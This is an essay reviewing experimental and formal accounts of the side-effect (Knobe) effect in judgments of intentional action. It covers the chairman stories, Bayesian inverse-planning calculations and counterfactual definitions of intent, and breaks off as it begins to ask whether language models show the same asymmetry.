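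A norm, moral or not, gives people a reason to follow it whatever else they want, so we learn little about someone by watching him follow one. If he breaks it, something must have outweighed that reason. Uttich and Lombrozo call this the "rational scientist" view. An observer starts with a rough idea of what the agent wants and values, based partly on the norms that apply to him. She revises that idea when she sees what he does, and seeing him break a norm can change it a lot. She then uses the revised idea to judge whether he acted intentionally. Norms affect her judgment only as evidence about him, whereas Knobe thinks that people need a moral standard to make that judgment even once they know exactly what the agent's attitude is.

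One objection is that the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment in both stories, which seems to leave nothing to infer. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that by starting the harmful programme, which a person who cared would have hesitated to do, he shows that he values profit more than the part of the environment he will damage. Starting the helpful programme doesn't show this, since even a passionate environmentalist would have started it.

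If this is right, a value-learning system should not try to remove the asymmetry, because it comes from a sound way of learning about people.

### Keeping the harm the same

The original stories can't test this view, because harming the environment is both bad and a breach of a norm. Uttich and Lombrozo separated the two in an experiment with 300 Berkeley undergraduates. In one story, a programme has a 25% chance of harming the environment, the chairman doesn't care, and the harm happens. Some participants read that the industry standard allowed risks below 45%, so the chairman complied, while others read that the limit was 5%, so he broke it. In another pair of stories, with no moral content, the chairman's plan turns the company's gizmos black. The industry convention was colours darker than blue in one story and lighter than blue in the other, so black either followed the convention or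 broke it.

Participants rated side effects as more intentional when the side effects broke a norm, and this difference was not significantly larger for moral norms than for conventions. The two stories in each pair had the same side effect, so its badness can't explain the higher ratings, unless people used the industry standard to judge how bad a 25% risk is.

But the difference was small. In the environmental story, the averages were 5.2 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. A repeat with 431 people gave 4.96 for breaking the standard and 4.42 for keeping it. This half-point difference is reliable, but the original chairman stories produced a gap of more than three points in *Many Labs 2*. Uttich and Lombrozo point out that both groups were probably also applying the ordinary norm against harming the environment, which would shrink the difference. That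 is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much of the original effect comes from norm-breaking.

Their second experiment reversed the norms. They asked 96 students to imagine being the assistant to a superhero or to a supervillain, whose henchmen are supposed to do as much evil as they can. In one of the supervillain stories, a henchman robs a bank using a neurotoxin. He knows that it will also make the townspeople sicker (or healthier), and he doesn't care. Participants rated harm as more intentional than help in the superhero's world, as usual, but not in the supervillain's world, where the average for help was a little higher. Yet when they answered from their own point of view, they still thought the harm was bad and the help was good.

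Participants in this experiment had to judge intention as if the supervillain had asked them, so they may have reported what a loyal assistant would say about Bob rather than what they themselves thought. Each version of each story also had only eight participants.

A third experiment tested whether people learn more about an agent when he breaks a norm. Some of the 156 students read the harm story, some read the help story, and some learned only that the man was the chairman of a company. They then predicted his next decision. Those who read the harm story were more likely than those who read the help story to expect him to harm the environment and to violate ethical standards in general. A similar pair of stories about a doctor gave weaker results that were not quite statistically significant.

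In the experiment by Cova, Dupoux and Jacob, nobody who read the harm story expected the chairman to pay ten dollars to harm the environment. That is compatible with Uttich and Lombrozo's result if readers think he will tolerate harm again but won't seek it out. Uttich and Lombrozo asked only whether his next decision would help or harm, so their question could not separate these two expectations. A system trying to learn what the chairman wants would need to separate them.

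### Breaking a bad law

Sometimes a norm forbids something good. In 2007, Knobe described a businessman in Nazi Germany whose plan will increase profits but also break a law for identifying people by race so the regime can persecute them. He doesn't care about the law either way. Most people said he broke it intentionally. When the plan happened to comply with the law, most people said he did not comply intentionally.

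If people simply called bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional, they would have given the opposite answers. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the ‘Trade-off Hypothesis’ Worth Trading For?*, note that Knobe abandoned this simple rule in 2007. The rational scientist view fits the case better. Even a reader who thinks the law is wicked knows that the businessman had strong reasons to obey it, if only out of fear, so she learns something about him when he breaks it.

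*What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* (Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy, 2019) describes and tests a simpler explanation from the philosopher Richard Holton. He argues that someone breaks a norm intentionally if he knows he is breaking it, but follows one intentionally only if he lets it guide him. So a man whose old car can't go faster than 30 miles an hour isn't intentionally keeping to the speed limit, and the businessman isn't intentionally complying with a law he ignores.

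Holton's explanation fits the Nazi case especially well because Knobe asked about breaking and following the law itself. To explain the original stories, Holton also has to assume that people infer "he intentionally caused the harm" from "he intentionally broke a norm".

### Children and the planet Zeik

If the effect depends on norms in general, it may appear in children who know little about morality but understand rules. Earlier studies had found it in four- and five-year-olds, but Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, noticed that the wording of the stories could have produced the result. In those stories, a boy brings a frog to a girl's house. If she will be upset, he brings it "anyway", which suggests that he thought about her feelings and overrode them. If she will be happy, he brings it "just for himself".

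Rakoczy and colleagues kept the wording the same. In one of their stories, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage to play with it, but a bunny will come out too. Some children heard that the bunny makes a baby happy or frightened, and others heard that it follows or breaks a rule of "Filla Land" about whether bunnies are supposed to run around the room. The main analysis included the 46 children who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They said "intentionally" more often when the side effect frightened the baby or broke the rule, but still only about half the time. The type of norm made no detectable difference, but with 23 children in each group, the study could have missed a small or medium one.

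Children of this age don't yet pick up on what remarks imply the way adults do, so the result counts against the pragmatic account. It counts less clearly against the blame-bias account, because a child may think breaking any rule is naughty, even a silly one.

Proft and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in adults, using versions of a story about Snoj, who lives on the planet Zeik and wants his tree to grow as high as possible. He buys a fertiliser that will also affect the flowers nearby, which he doesn't care about. In the moral version, it kills a neighbour's beloved flowers or makes more of them grow. In the other three versions, it produces blue or yellow flowers, and yellow is the colour a rule requires, the colour everyone chooses to plant, or the colour all flowers on Zeik happen to be.

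In the first study, 320 people rated how intentionally Snoj brought about the side effect. Separate groups of 240 to 280 people each answered one of the other questions in the table. Proft and colleagues reasoned that any factor that produces the side-effect effect should differ between the norm-breaking and norm-following versions in the same cases where the intentionality ratings differ. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales. Positive numbers are differences in the direction the explanation requires, and parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant.

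| Question | Neighbour's flowers | Rule | Custom | Natural colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Snoj do it intentionally? | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.10 | (−0.30) |
| Ought he to buy the fertiliser? | 2.47 | 2.00 | (0.47) | (0.73) |
| Would others on Zeik say he ought to? | 2.15 | 2.97 | 2.44 | 1.24 |
| Was it surprising? | (0.82) | 1.03 | (0.66) | 1.20 |
| Can one blame him? | 2.40 | 1.47 | (0.20) | (−0.20) |
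| What attitude do people on Zeik normally have? | 2.23 | 1.40 | 1.70 | (−0.40) |

Only the default attitudes in the last row follow the same pattern as the intentionality ratings. People did not blame Snoj more for growing blue flowers where everyone else plants yellow ones, or think he ought to avoid it, but they still rated it as more intentional. This is evidence against both the blame-bias account and Holton's explanation. People did blame Snoj for breaking the silly rule about colours, so an effect with conventional rules, like the one found in children, doesn't rule out blame as the explanation.

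In the sixth study, Proft and colleagues changed the default attitude directly. They gave 80 participants the story in which all flowers are naturally yellow and Snoj's fertiliser produces blue ones. They added a sentence saying that most people on Zeik would be either reluctant or excited about blue flowers. The average intentionality rating was 4.35 in the reluctant version and 3.18 in the excited version.

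This is valuable support for Knobe's account, because critics had complained that nobody measured its default. But in the first study, the evidence that the effect differed between types of norm fell just short of significance (p = .054), and Proft and colleagues accept that the added sentence may have made people blame Snoj more.

The results for natural colour count against Uttich and Lombrozo's suggestion that people also learn from broken statistical patterns, but are less of a problem for their main argument, which is about norms that give people reasons. Snoj has no reason to avoid blue flowers if flowers just happen to be yellow, whereas if everyone around him dislikes blue ones, he has a reason that his wish for a tall tree must outweigh.

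Papadopoulos (2024) tested the rational scientist view differently, by giving agents psychiatric diagnoses to change the norms people applied to them. The intentionality ratings did not change accordingly. This is evidence against the view if the diagnoses changed what people expected of the agents, but a diagnosis may also affect how much control people think someone has.

### Costs and benefits

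Edouard Machery thinks the effect has nothing to do with morality. His trade-off hypothesis, from *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), is that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit, and they think of such costs as intentional. Helping the environment isn't a cost, so they don't think of it as intentional.

Machery wrote the story about Joe's smoothie to test this. In a matching story, the largest smoothie comes in a commemorative cup, which Joe says he doesn't care about. Each of 126 students read one of the two stories. Of those who read about the extra dollar, 95% said Joe paid it intentionally, and of those who read about the cup, 45% said he got it intentionally. In both groups, most thought what Joe did was neither blameworthy nor praiseworthy. Paying an extra dollar is unwelcome but breaks no norm, so this seems good evidence that a cost is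 enough.

Phelan and Sarkissian objected that paying the extra dollar is Joe's means of getting his smoothie, not a side effect, so it is no surprise that people think he pays it intentionally.

Machery had also tried a story without this problem. John diverts a runaway trolley to save five workmen, knowing it will kill another workman on the side track. In the matching story, he saves the five and also a dog he doesn't care about. Most people thought both outcomes were appropriate, but 56% said he intentionally caused the death and only 23% said he intentionally saved the dog. Phelan and Sarkissian replied that an appropriate death is still a bad thing, so an account based on badness predicts the same answers. The stories also differ in that John expresses indifference only to the dog.

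They also asked whose costs matter. If a side effect only has to seem like a cost to the reader, the trade-off hypothesis is close to Knobe's old rule about bad side effects. If it has to be a cost to the agent, there is a counterexample from Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow. A terrorist learns that his son is in a nightclub where someone has planted a bomb. He defuses it, knowing that he will also save many Americans whom he wants dead. By his own standards, saving them is wrong and a heavy cost, though the result is good. But Cova found that only 23% of people said he saved the Americans intentionally.

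Phelan and Sarkissian then gave each of 294 students one of four new versions of Knobe's story about the lieutenant. In these versions, he cares about his soldiers either more than anyone or not at all, and the hill is either vital to the campaign or one he knows he will lose almost at once. This table shows how many people said he intentionally caused the soldiers' deaths.

| Lieutenant | Vital hill | Worthless hill |
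|---|---|---|
| Says he cares | 45% | 71% |
| Says he doesn't care | 50% | 76% |

The lieutenant who cares about his men and sacrifices some of them for a vital hill makes the clearest trade-off but got the lowest figure, which is strong evidence against Machery's hypothesis.

The lieutenant's stated concern made no significant difference, which is odd because an agent's concern has mattered a great deal in other stories. Hindriks reports in *Normativity in Action* that when Guglielmo and Malle's chairman regretted the harm, the share of people who called it intentional fell from 87% to 40%. Phelan and Sarkissian suggest that people don't believe a lieutenant who says he loves his soldiers and then sends them to die for a hill he can't keep.

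They think people call the deaths intentional because they see the lieutenant's real attitude as blameworthy. But the rational scientist view explains the figures just as well. A lieutenant who cares deeply about his soldiers might still sacrifice some of them for a vital hill, but if he sacrifices them for a worthless one, he can't care about them very much, whatever he says.

### Whose norms count?

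Hindriks thinks that whether a side effect is intentional depends on how the agent responds to a normative reason, meaning a consideration that counts for or against an action whether or not it motivates the agent. In his view, the indifferent chairman harms intentionally because he ignores a reason against the programme, but ignoring a reason in favour of it is not enough to make the help intentional. Hindriks thinks this distinction is useful because it matches the different requirements for blame and praise.

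An advantage of this account is that whether an agent acted intentionally depends only on his own frame of mind. For this to work, the agent must believe that the side effect counts against his action. Hindriks should therefore predict that people won't call a harm intentional if the agent neither cares about it nor sees anything wrong with it.

Cova tested this with a story about a racist who believes non-white people should die, though he feels no hatred towards them. He diverts a trolley to save five white workmen. In one version, this also kills a black workman, and the racist thinks he should be glad but doesn't care. In the other, it also saves a black workman, and he thinks he should be sorry but doesn't care. By his standards, only saving the black workman is bad, so on Hindriks's account it should seem more intentional than killing him. But the 83 people who saw these outcomes as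 side effects rated the killing as more intentional, with an average of 4.30 out of 7, compared with 3.07 for saving him.

Hindriks's account also had trouble explaining people's answers to the original stories. Cova asked readers of the harm story whether the chairman thought harming the environment was a reason not to start the programme. Their average agreement was only 1.65 out of 7, but they still rated the harm as much more intentional than readers of the help story rated the help (5.35 versus 1.61). Hindriks could drop the requirement that the agent recognises the reason. But then people's answers would depend on what they themselves think is a reason, and the account would lose its main advantage.

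The racist is also a problem for Uttich and Lombrozo. They say a norm is evidence about an agent only if it applies to him and so gives him a reason to follow it. The racist breaks his own norm when he saves the black workman, so the rescue should be the more revealing act. The philosopher Ron Mallon had already found a similar result with a terrorist who thinks it would be good to harm Australians. People said he intentionally harmed Australians as a side effect of attacking Americans, but did not intentionally help orphans. Uttich and Lombrozo replied that people must suspend their own norms to judge the terrorist by his, and may not do so unless the story makes his norms very explicit.

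That reply is plausible, but it limits how far the asymmetry can count as a good way to gather evidence. People in the supervillain experiment used the villain's norms because the researchers told them to. Without that instruction, Cova's participants seem to have used their own. If an observer and an agent have different norms, the observer may think the agent overrode a reason he never thought he had, and so misjudge what he values.

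### Values and causes

Chandra Sripada and Sara Konrath proposed in 2011 that people consider an agent's "deep self", meaning his lasting values as opposed to his passing desires. Readers assume that the chairman's values are hostile to the environment. Harming it expresses those values and helping it doesn't, so only the harm seems intentional. Using path analysis, Sripada and Konrath found that people's answers depended on the values they attributed to the chairman, not on their moral judgments of him. As with the studies of blame, this method can't establish causation. But the deep-self account fits Cova's result, because the killing matches the racist's values and the rescue doesn't. To explain the Nazi case, the account would have to assume that readers think the businessman has a lasting disregard for the law.

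In 2021, Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German suggested a different definition, in which people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it happened because of how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. To judge this, people can imagine the same agent with a more normal attitude. If the chairman had cared about the environment as much as people normally do, he might have cancelled the harmful programme, so his indifference helped to cause the harm. He would have started the helpful programme anyway, so his indifference did not help to cause the benefit. Quillien and German found that people's judgments of cause and intention were closely related, including in stories with unusual causal structures.

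This definition fits several other results. A businessman with a normal fear of breaking Nazi laws would probably have changed his plan. A lieutenant with normal concern for his men would still have attacked the vital hill but not the worthless one. A normal attitude would not have stopped Snoj from growing blue flowers on a planet where nobody minds them. The definition fits the trolley story less well. Most people would divert the trolley however reluctant they were to kill the workman, yet more than half of Machery's participants said John caused the death intentionally.

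An observer who judges this way needs a view of what attitude is normal, as in Knobe's account, but she doesn't have to believe that the chairman wanted to harm the environment.

The table shows one result that fits each account well and one that fits it badly.

| Account | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rational scientist | The same risk seems more intentional when it exceeds the industry limit | The racist's killing seems more intentional than his rescue |
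| Holton's norm-breaking | The businessman breaks the Nazi law intentionally but does not comply with it intentionally | Blue flowers seem more intentional where they break a custom that people don't think Snoj ought to follow |
| Default attitude | The four types of norm on Zeik | The Nazi law, unless the default is to favour obeying it |
| Trade-off | The extra dollar and the free cup | Deaths seem less intentional when the hill is vital |
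| Ignored reason | Regret makes the harm seem less intentional | Readers don't think the chairman saw the harm as a reason against the programme |
| Deep self | The racist's killing seems more intentional than his rescue | The lieutenant's stated concern for his soldiers makes little difference |
| Causal link to attitudes | Deaths seem more intentional when the hill is worthless | Many people say John caused the workman's death intentionally |

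## What would a Bayesian model of goal inference say about the chairman?

Psychologists who study how people infer goals have a formula for the kind of reasoning Uttich and Lombrozo describe, in which an observer revises her idea of an agent when she sees what he does. We can put numbers into the formula to work out how much a rational observer would learn from each chairman's decision, and whether that could explain the side-effect effect.

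### Planning in reverse

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a belief when we get new evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people work out what someone is trying to do. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. An observer does the reverse, starting with the actions and asking which goals would make them sensible:

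P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

Here P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to".

- **P(goal | actions, situation)** is the posterior, which is how likely the observer thinks a goal is after seeing what the agent did.
- **P(actions | goal, situation)** is the likelihood, which is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way.
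- **P(goal | situation)** is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought the goal was before she saw the agent act.

The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal she considers, then scales the results to add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, she needs a theory of how people choose. Baker and colleagues assume that people are roughly rational. An agent usually takes the action that best serves his goal, and the worse an action is, the less likely he is to take it. A number we can call sharpness sets how reliably he chooses the best action. If it is zero, he chooses at random, and if it is very high, he almost always chooses the best one.

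In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and people rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to one of the destinations. People rated that destination less likely than when the wall had no gap. They were considering what the dot would have done if it had wanted to go there, as the formula requires. The version of the model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot's goal to change along the way.

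People don't always manage the full Bayesian calculation. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, had 47 adults guess which object an agent was collecting parts to build. The predictions of inverse planning correlated fairly well with their answers (.765), but a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to predict did better (.916). Inverse planning did worst when the agent still had many possible ways to finish. This matters little for the stories about the chairman, who has only two options.

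### What each decision reveals

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning from dots that only have destinations in a maze to agents with social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent who is trying to get up a hill. The same method can be used to infer how the chairman feels about the environment.

Suppose that profit is worth 1 to the chairman and that he gives the environment a weight of +1 if he cares about it, 0 if he is indifferent and −1 if he wants it harmed. The harmful programme is then worth 1 minus his weight, the helpful programme is worth 1 plus his weight, and rejecting either is worth 0. With a sharpness of 2, the chance that he starts a programme worth V is 1/(1 + e^(−2V)). Before he decides or says anything about the environment, the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that he cares, a 35% chance that he is indifferent and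 a 5% chance that he is hostile. These numbers are invented.

| His attitude | Before he decides | Chance he would start the harmful programme | After he starts it | Chance he would start the helpful programme | After he starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares (+1) | 60% | 50% | 46% | 98% | 64% |
| Indifferent (0) | 35% | 88% | 47% | 88% | 33% |
| Hostile (−1) | 5% | 98% | 7% | 50% | 3% |

We get the 46% by multiplying each prior by the chance that that type of chairman would start the harmful programme. This gives 0.300 for the chairman who cares, 0.308 for the indifferent one and 0.049 for the hostile one. The total is 0.657, and 0.300 is 46% of it.

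The harmful decision lowers the observer's belief that the chairman cares about the environment by 14 percentage points, while the helpful one raises it by only 4. This supports Uttich and Lombrozo's claim that harm is more revealing. Harm counts as bad in this calculation only in that the observer expects most chairmen to care about the environment. If she thought caring and hostility equally likely, at 32.5% each, the two decisions would be equally revealing. Harm would lower the chance that he cares to 21%, and help would lower the chance that he is hostile by the same amount.

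How much she learns also depends on the profit. If it were worth 3 instead of 1, even a chairman who cared would nearly always start the harmful programme, and her belief that he cares would stay at about 60%. Similarly, in the lieutenant stories, fewer people called the soldiers' deaths intentional when the hill was vital.

But the observer can learn more from harm without thinking that the harm was intentional. Suppose she calls a side effect intentional only if she thinks the chairman wanted it. The chance that he wanted harm is 7% after the harmful decision, while the chance that he wanted to help is 64% after the helpful one. She would therefore be much more willing to call the help intentional, which is the opposite of what most people do.

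### Does it matter that he says he doesn't care?

In Knobe's stories, the chairman also says that he doesn't care at all about the environment. If the observer believes him, she has nothing left to infer from his decision. The weight he gives the environment is 0 in both stories, so the difference between 46% and 64% disappears, and inverse planning explains none of the side-effect effect.

Perhaps readers don't believe him. A chairman who cares about the environment might pretend not to so that he sounds tough, and a hostile one might pretend to be indifferent because that sounds better than admitting he wants to do damage. Suppose that indifferent chairmen always say they don't care, hostile ones say it half the time and caring ones say it one time in ten. After the decision and the remark, the observer would give a 7% chance that the first chairman wanted to harm the environment and a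 16% chance that the second wanted to help it. Because she doubts what they say, she still judges the two chairmen differently, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in people's judgments.

To reverse it, she would have to think hostile chairmen are at least about twelve times as likely as caring ones to claim indifference. Even if hostile chairmen always claimed indifference and caring ones never did, the chance that the first chairman wanted the harm would be only 14%. She would find hostility more likely than indifference only if she believed from the start that hostile chairmen are nearly as common as indifferent ones.

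Some readers may believe something like that about company chairmen. This belief would fit the desire to harm that Guglielmo and Malle's participants attributed to the chairman, but it fits poorly with the experiment by Cova, Dupoux and Jacob, in which nobody expected him to pay ten dollars to cause more harm.

A simple Bayesian model can explain why a harmful decision tells us more about someone than a helpful one, but not why people call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. The model would also need a rule for getting from an observer's beliefs about the chairman to a judgment about whether he acted intentionally.

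### Formal definitions of intention

Several researchers have proposed exact definitions of intention, partly to apply the idea to machines. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, start with an influence diagram, a chart of an agent's choices, their effects and how much the agent values those effects. They find the agent's best plan and the best outcome he can foresee from it. Then they remove parts of that outcome from the diagram and check whether his best plan changes. They define his intention as the smallest set of parts whose removal would make him choose differently.

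They illustrate this with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, an agent diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. If we remove his death from the diagram, the agent still diverts the trolley, so she did not intend his death. In the other version, the side track loops back to the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If we remove the collision, diverting the trolley is pointless, so the agent intended to hit him. But she did not intend to kill him, because the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived.

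By the same test, both chairmen intended the profit, and neither intended the harm or help that came with it. Each would have no reason to start the programme without the profit, but would still start it if it had no side effect.

Inferring intention is harder when an agent has more than one reason to act. A hostile chairman wants both the profit and the harm, and either would be enough to make him start the programme. If we test his intentions by removing one outcome at a time, his choice never changes, so it looks as if he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss this problem using a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. They solve it by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if the agent were going to get them anyway, would make some other action at least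 as good. For the hostile chairman, this set contains both the profit and the harm. For the indifferent chairman, it contains only the profit.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of his action if some other action would be just as good for him were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without the fire, he would have no reason to start it. But if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

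Ward and colleagues also define intention by how an agent's behaviour would adapt if someone changed his situation. The two definitions agree if the agent would still choose the best action after any such change. This suggests that we could study the chairman without asking him anything, by offering him the same profit without the programme and seeing whether he still wants to start it.

These definitions are about what an agent intends, which Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish from whether he acts intentionally. That fits Knobe's follow-up experiment, in which far more people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally than said that harming it was his intention. If the definitions are right about intention, the people who said "intentionally" need not be wrong about it, since they may have been answering a different question.

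### Intending what you merely foresee

Criminal law has reason to consider more than what an agent is aiming at. Hal Ashton, a researcher at University College London, uses the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want to kill the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Under English law, this can still be murder. Lawyers call it *direct* intent when someone aims at a result, and *oblique* intent when they foresee it as a virtually certain side effect.

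Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that the 2015 and 2018 definitions don't count the passengers' deaths as intended, and adds a definition of oblique intent to each. Roughly, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some high threshold, given either that he acts or that he achieves his aim. The second condition covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If it has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the bomber achieves his aim.

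Neither condition refers to what the agent values or whether the side effect is good. The vice-president tells both chairmen what the programme will do, so each obliquely intends his side effect. A formal definition of oblique intent therefore treats the two stories alike. The definitions of direct intent also treat them alike, but under those definitions neither chairman intends his side effect.

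*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws a less clear boundary between the two kinds of intent. Under its definition, an agent directly intends a result if he could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that his action can cause it, and aims at it. But Ashton counts the agent as having an "implicit" aim whenever he had another option that he thought less likely to cause the result. Both chairmen could have rejected the programme, so on a literal reading one directly intended the harm and the other directly intended the help.

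Ashton defends the implicit aim as a reflection of what courts do. Courts can't observe a defendant's aim directly, so if he fires a loaded gun at someone's head, they infer it from his choice. That is reasonable for the gunman, but the clause is too broad. The bomber could also have chosen not to use the bomb, so the clause would make the passengers' deaths directly intended, although Ashton uses them as the standard example of oblique intent.

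| Definition | Did he intend the harm? | Did he intend the help? |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | No | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues | No | No |
| Ashton, direct intent with an explicit aim | No | No |
| Ashton, direct intent with an implicit aim | Yes | Yes |
| Ashton, oblique intent | Yes | Yes |
| Most people's answers about "intentionally" | Yes | No |

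Direct and oblique intent resemble the two meanings of "intentionally" that Nichols and Ulatowski found. None of the definitions matches the most common pair of answers. To get that pair, we would have to use oblique intent for harm and direct intent for help.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the two chairmen differently only when they assign blame and praise. In their model, an agent's degree of blame for an outcome depends on how much more likely he made it than if he had acted otherwise. They reduce the blame if he would have had to give up a lot to act otherwise. The harmful chairman raised the chance of harm from 0 to 1, so he gets full blame unless we reduce it for the profit he would have lost. They give no praise for an outcome the agent did not intend, so the helpful chairman gets none. This resembles the ratings in Knobe's first experiments, where people gave a lot of blame and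 little praise, but it doesn't require any difference between the two men's intentions.

The law can also judge harms differently without changing the definition of intent. Ashton points out that a surgeon may have to injure a patient badly to save his life. By some definitions, she intends the injury, directly or obliquely, but other legal principles excuse her from culpability.

### Where moral values can enter

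Moral values could most obviously influence a Bayesian model through the observer's prior. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) argue that people could not infer goals without strong prior assumptions. Suppose a student raises her hand in class. She signals that she wants to answer a question, but she may also hit someone who has just stood up and create a small breeze. The movement alone doesn't show which of these she was trying to do. Assuming that she acted efficiently doesn't always help either, because one action can be an efficient way to produce several effects.

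Levine and colleagues propose that people solve this problem with a "good intention prior". When an action has a good effect and a bad one, people presume that the agent intended only the good effect, unless they have evidence otherwise. In a trolley case, for example, they presume that someone who diverts the trolley wants to save the five people, not to kill the one. Levine and colleagues report evidence for this from experiments with adults and preschool children. They leave open whether people learn the presumption from experience or are born with it.

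If they are right, moral valence affects goal attribution itself, but it makes observers less likely to think that someone was trying to do harm, whereas the side-effect effect makes them more likely to say that he did harm intentionally. Leslie also helped find the side-effect effect in young children, so both tendencies seem to appear early in life. They can coexist if people use different rules to decide what an agent was trying to do and whether he did something intentionally. The chairman's remark could also overturn the presumption that he means well, because someone who says he doesn't care about the environment has given us a reason not to assume it.

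If people usually do intend the good effects of their actions, a prior like this will make an observer right more often. But she first has to decide which effects are good, and she may use her own standards instead of the agent's. If she wrongly assumes that the agent shares her values, she will start with the wrong prior and may need a lot of evidence to correct it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid some of this problem by treating norms as something the observer has to infer. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from one person and towards two others. If all three are strangers, people infer that she intended to kill the two. If the one person is her brother, they infer that she follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, and that she did not intend to kill anybody. The model calculates how likely each combination of intentions, desires and norms is, given what she did. Because the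 agent may or may not follow the norm, an observer can recognise it without sharing it.

A modeller's values can also affect the definition of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an agent's action with a set of alternatives that the modeller chooses, and they say this set may include what society regards as the moral choice. They imagine someone who can save either George or two other people, but would ruin his new shoes by saving the two. He saves George. Compared only with doing nothing, this action shows that he intended to save George, but if the alternatives also include saving the two others, he intended to keep his shoes clean as well.

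This flexibility can't produce the side-effect effect for a chairman who is indifferent to the harm. He gains and loses nothing from the harm itself, so guaranteeing it would never make another option more attractive to him. The harm therefore can't belong to the smallest set of outcomes that would change his choice, whichever alternatives we include. The man with the new shoes is different because he cares about his shoes.

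### Can good Bayesians show the side-effect effect?

*Person as moral scientist* (Humphrey, 2010), a commentary on Knobe's 2010 article, argues that Knobe's own experiments show people behaving as "good Bayesians who take account of prior knowledge". The calculation partly supports this claim. An observer who expects most people to care about the environment should learn more from a harmful decision than from a helpful one. But once she knows the chairman's attitude, she can't use Bayes' rule alone to decide whether to call the side effect intentional, because that also depends on what "intentionally" means.

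Her prior might still help to explain her answer if she compares the chairman's attitude with the one she expected, using her expectation in place of Knobe's default attitude. In the worked example, the average weight she expects him to give the environment is 0.55, so she expects his attitude to be −0.55 towards harming it and +0.55 towards helping it. If she believes he is indifferent, his attitude is 0.55 higher than she expected in the harm story and 0.55 lower in the help story. With the margin of 0.5 that we used to illustrate Knobe's account, she would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional.

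She could get the same pair of answers by asking how the chairman's indifference affected each outcome, as Quillien and German suggest. An indifferent chairman would start either programme 88% of the time. A chairman who cared would start the harmful programme 50% of the time, so indifference raises the chance of harm by 38 percentage points, and the harm happened partly because of it. A chairman who cared would start the helpful programme 98% of the time, so indifference lowers the chance of help by 10 points, and the help happened despite it.

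Under both rules, the observer can have exactly the same view of the two chairmen's minds and still give different answers about intention. She also doesn't need to know whether the outcome is good or bad, as long as she knows what attitude to expect. But we chose the numbers and the rules knowing what people usually answer, so getting the right pattern is not evidence that people think this way.

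Other models make moral valence an explicit input. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts into equations a theory by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators. According to this theory, people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. If one of the two is missing, they look for somebody to fill the role. They may see society as the victim of a crime that hurt no one in particular, for instance, or blame fate for an accident. Varshney adds a rule for inferring intention:

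inferred intention = g(valence of the outcome, intention)

The function g returns a higher value when the outcome is bad. Varshney cites the side-effect effect as the evidence for this rule, and says that people treat suffering as evidence that someone meant to cause it.

The rule gives the usual answers about the chairman, but it explains little, because Varshney builds the asymmetry into g without otherwise saying how g works. Varshney also applies Bayes' rule to the inference, so that the probability of an intention depends on how likely the suffering would be if the agent had that intention. That version doesn't produce the asymmetry by itself. In the paper's basic equations, suffering depends on the harmful action and the victim's vulnerability, but not on what the agent intended. An observer who knows what the agent did therefore can't learn anything more about his intention from the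 suffering. Varshney has to add a separate link from suffering to intention, and acknowledges that this departs from standard causal models.

Varshney aimed to formalize an existing theory, not test it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The flowers on the planet Zeik are a useful test because they are neither morally good nor bad. People still rated the blue flowers as more intentional when they read that most inhabitants would be reluctant to have them, which is what a rule based on expected attitudes predicts. A rule based on moral valence predicts this only if readers thought the inhabitants' reluctance made the blue flowers bad.

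## Do language models show the same asymmetry?

The formal definitions of intention treat the two chairmen alike, so a modeller who wants the usual human answers has to build the asymmetry in. Language models might acquire it from the human writing they are trained on. How they answer questions about intention matters because a value-learning system that works from descriptions of what people do would probably use a language model to interpret those descriptions.

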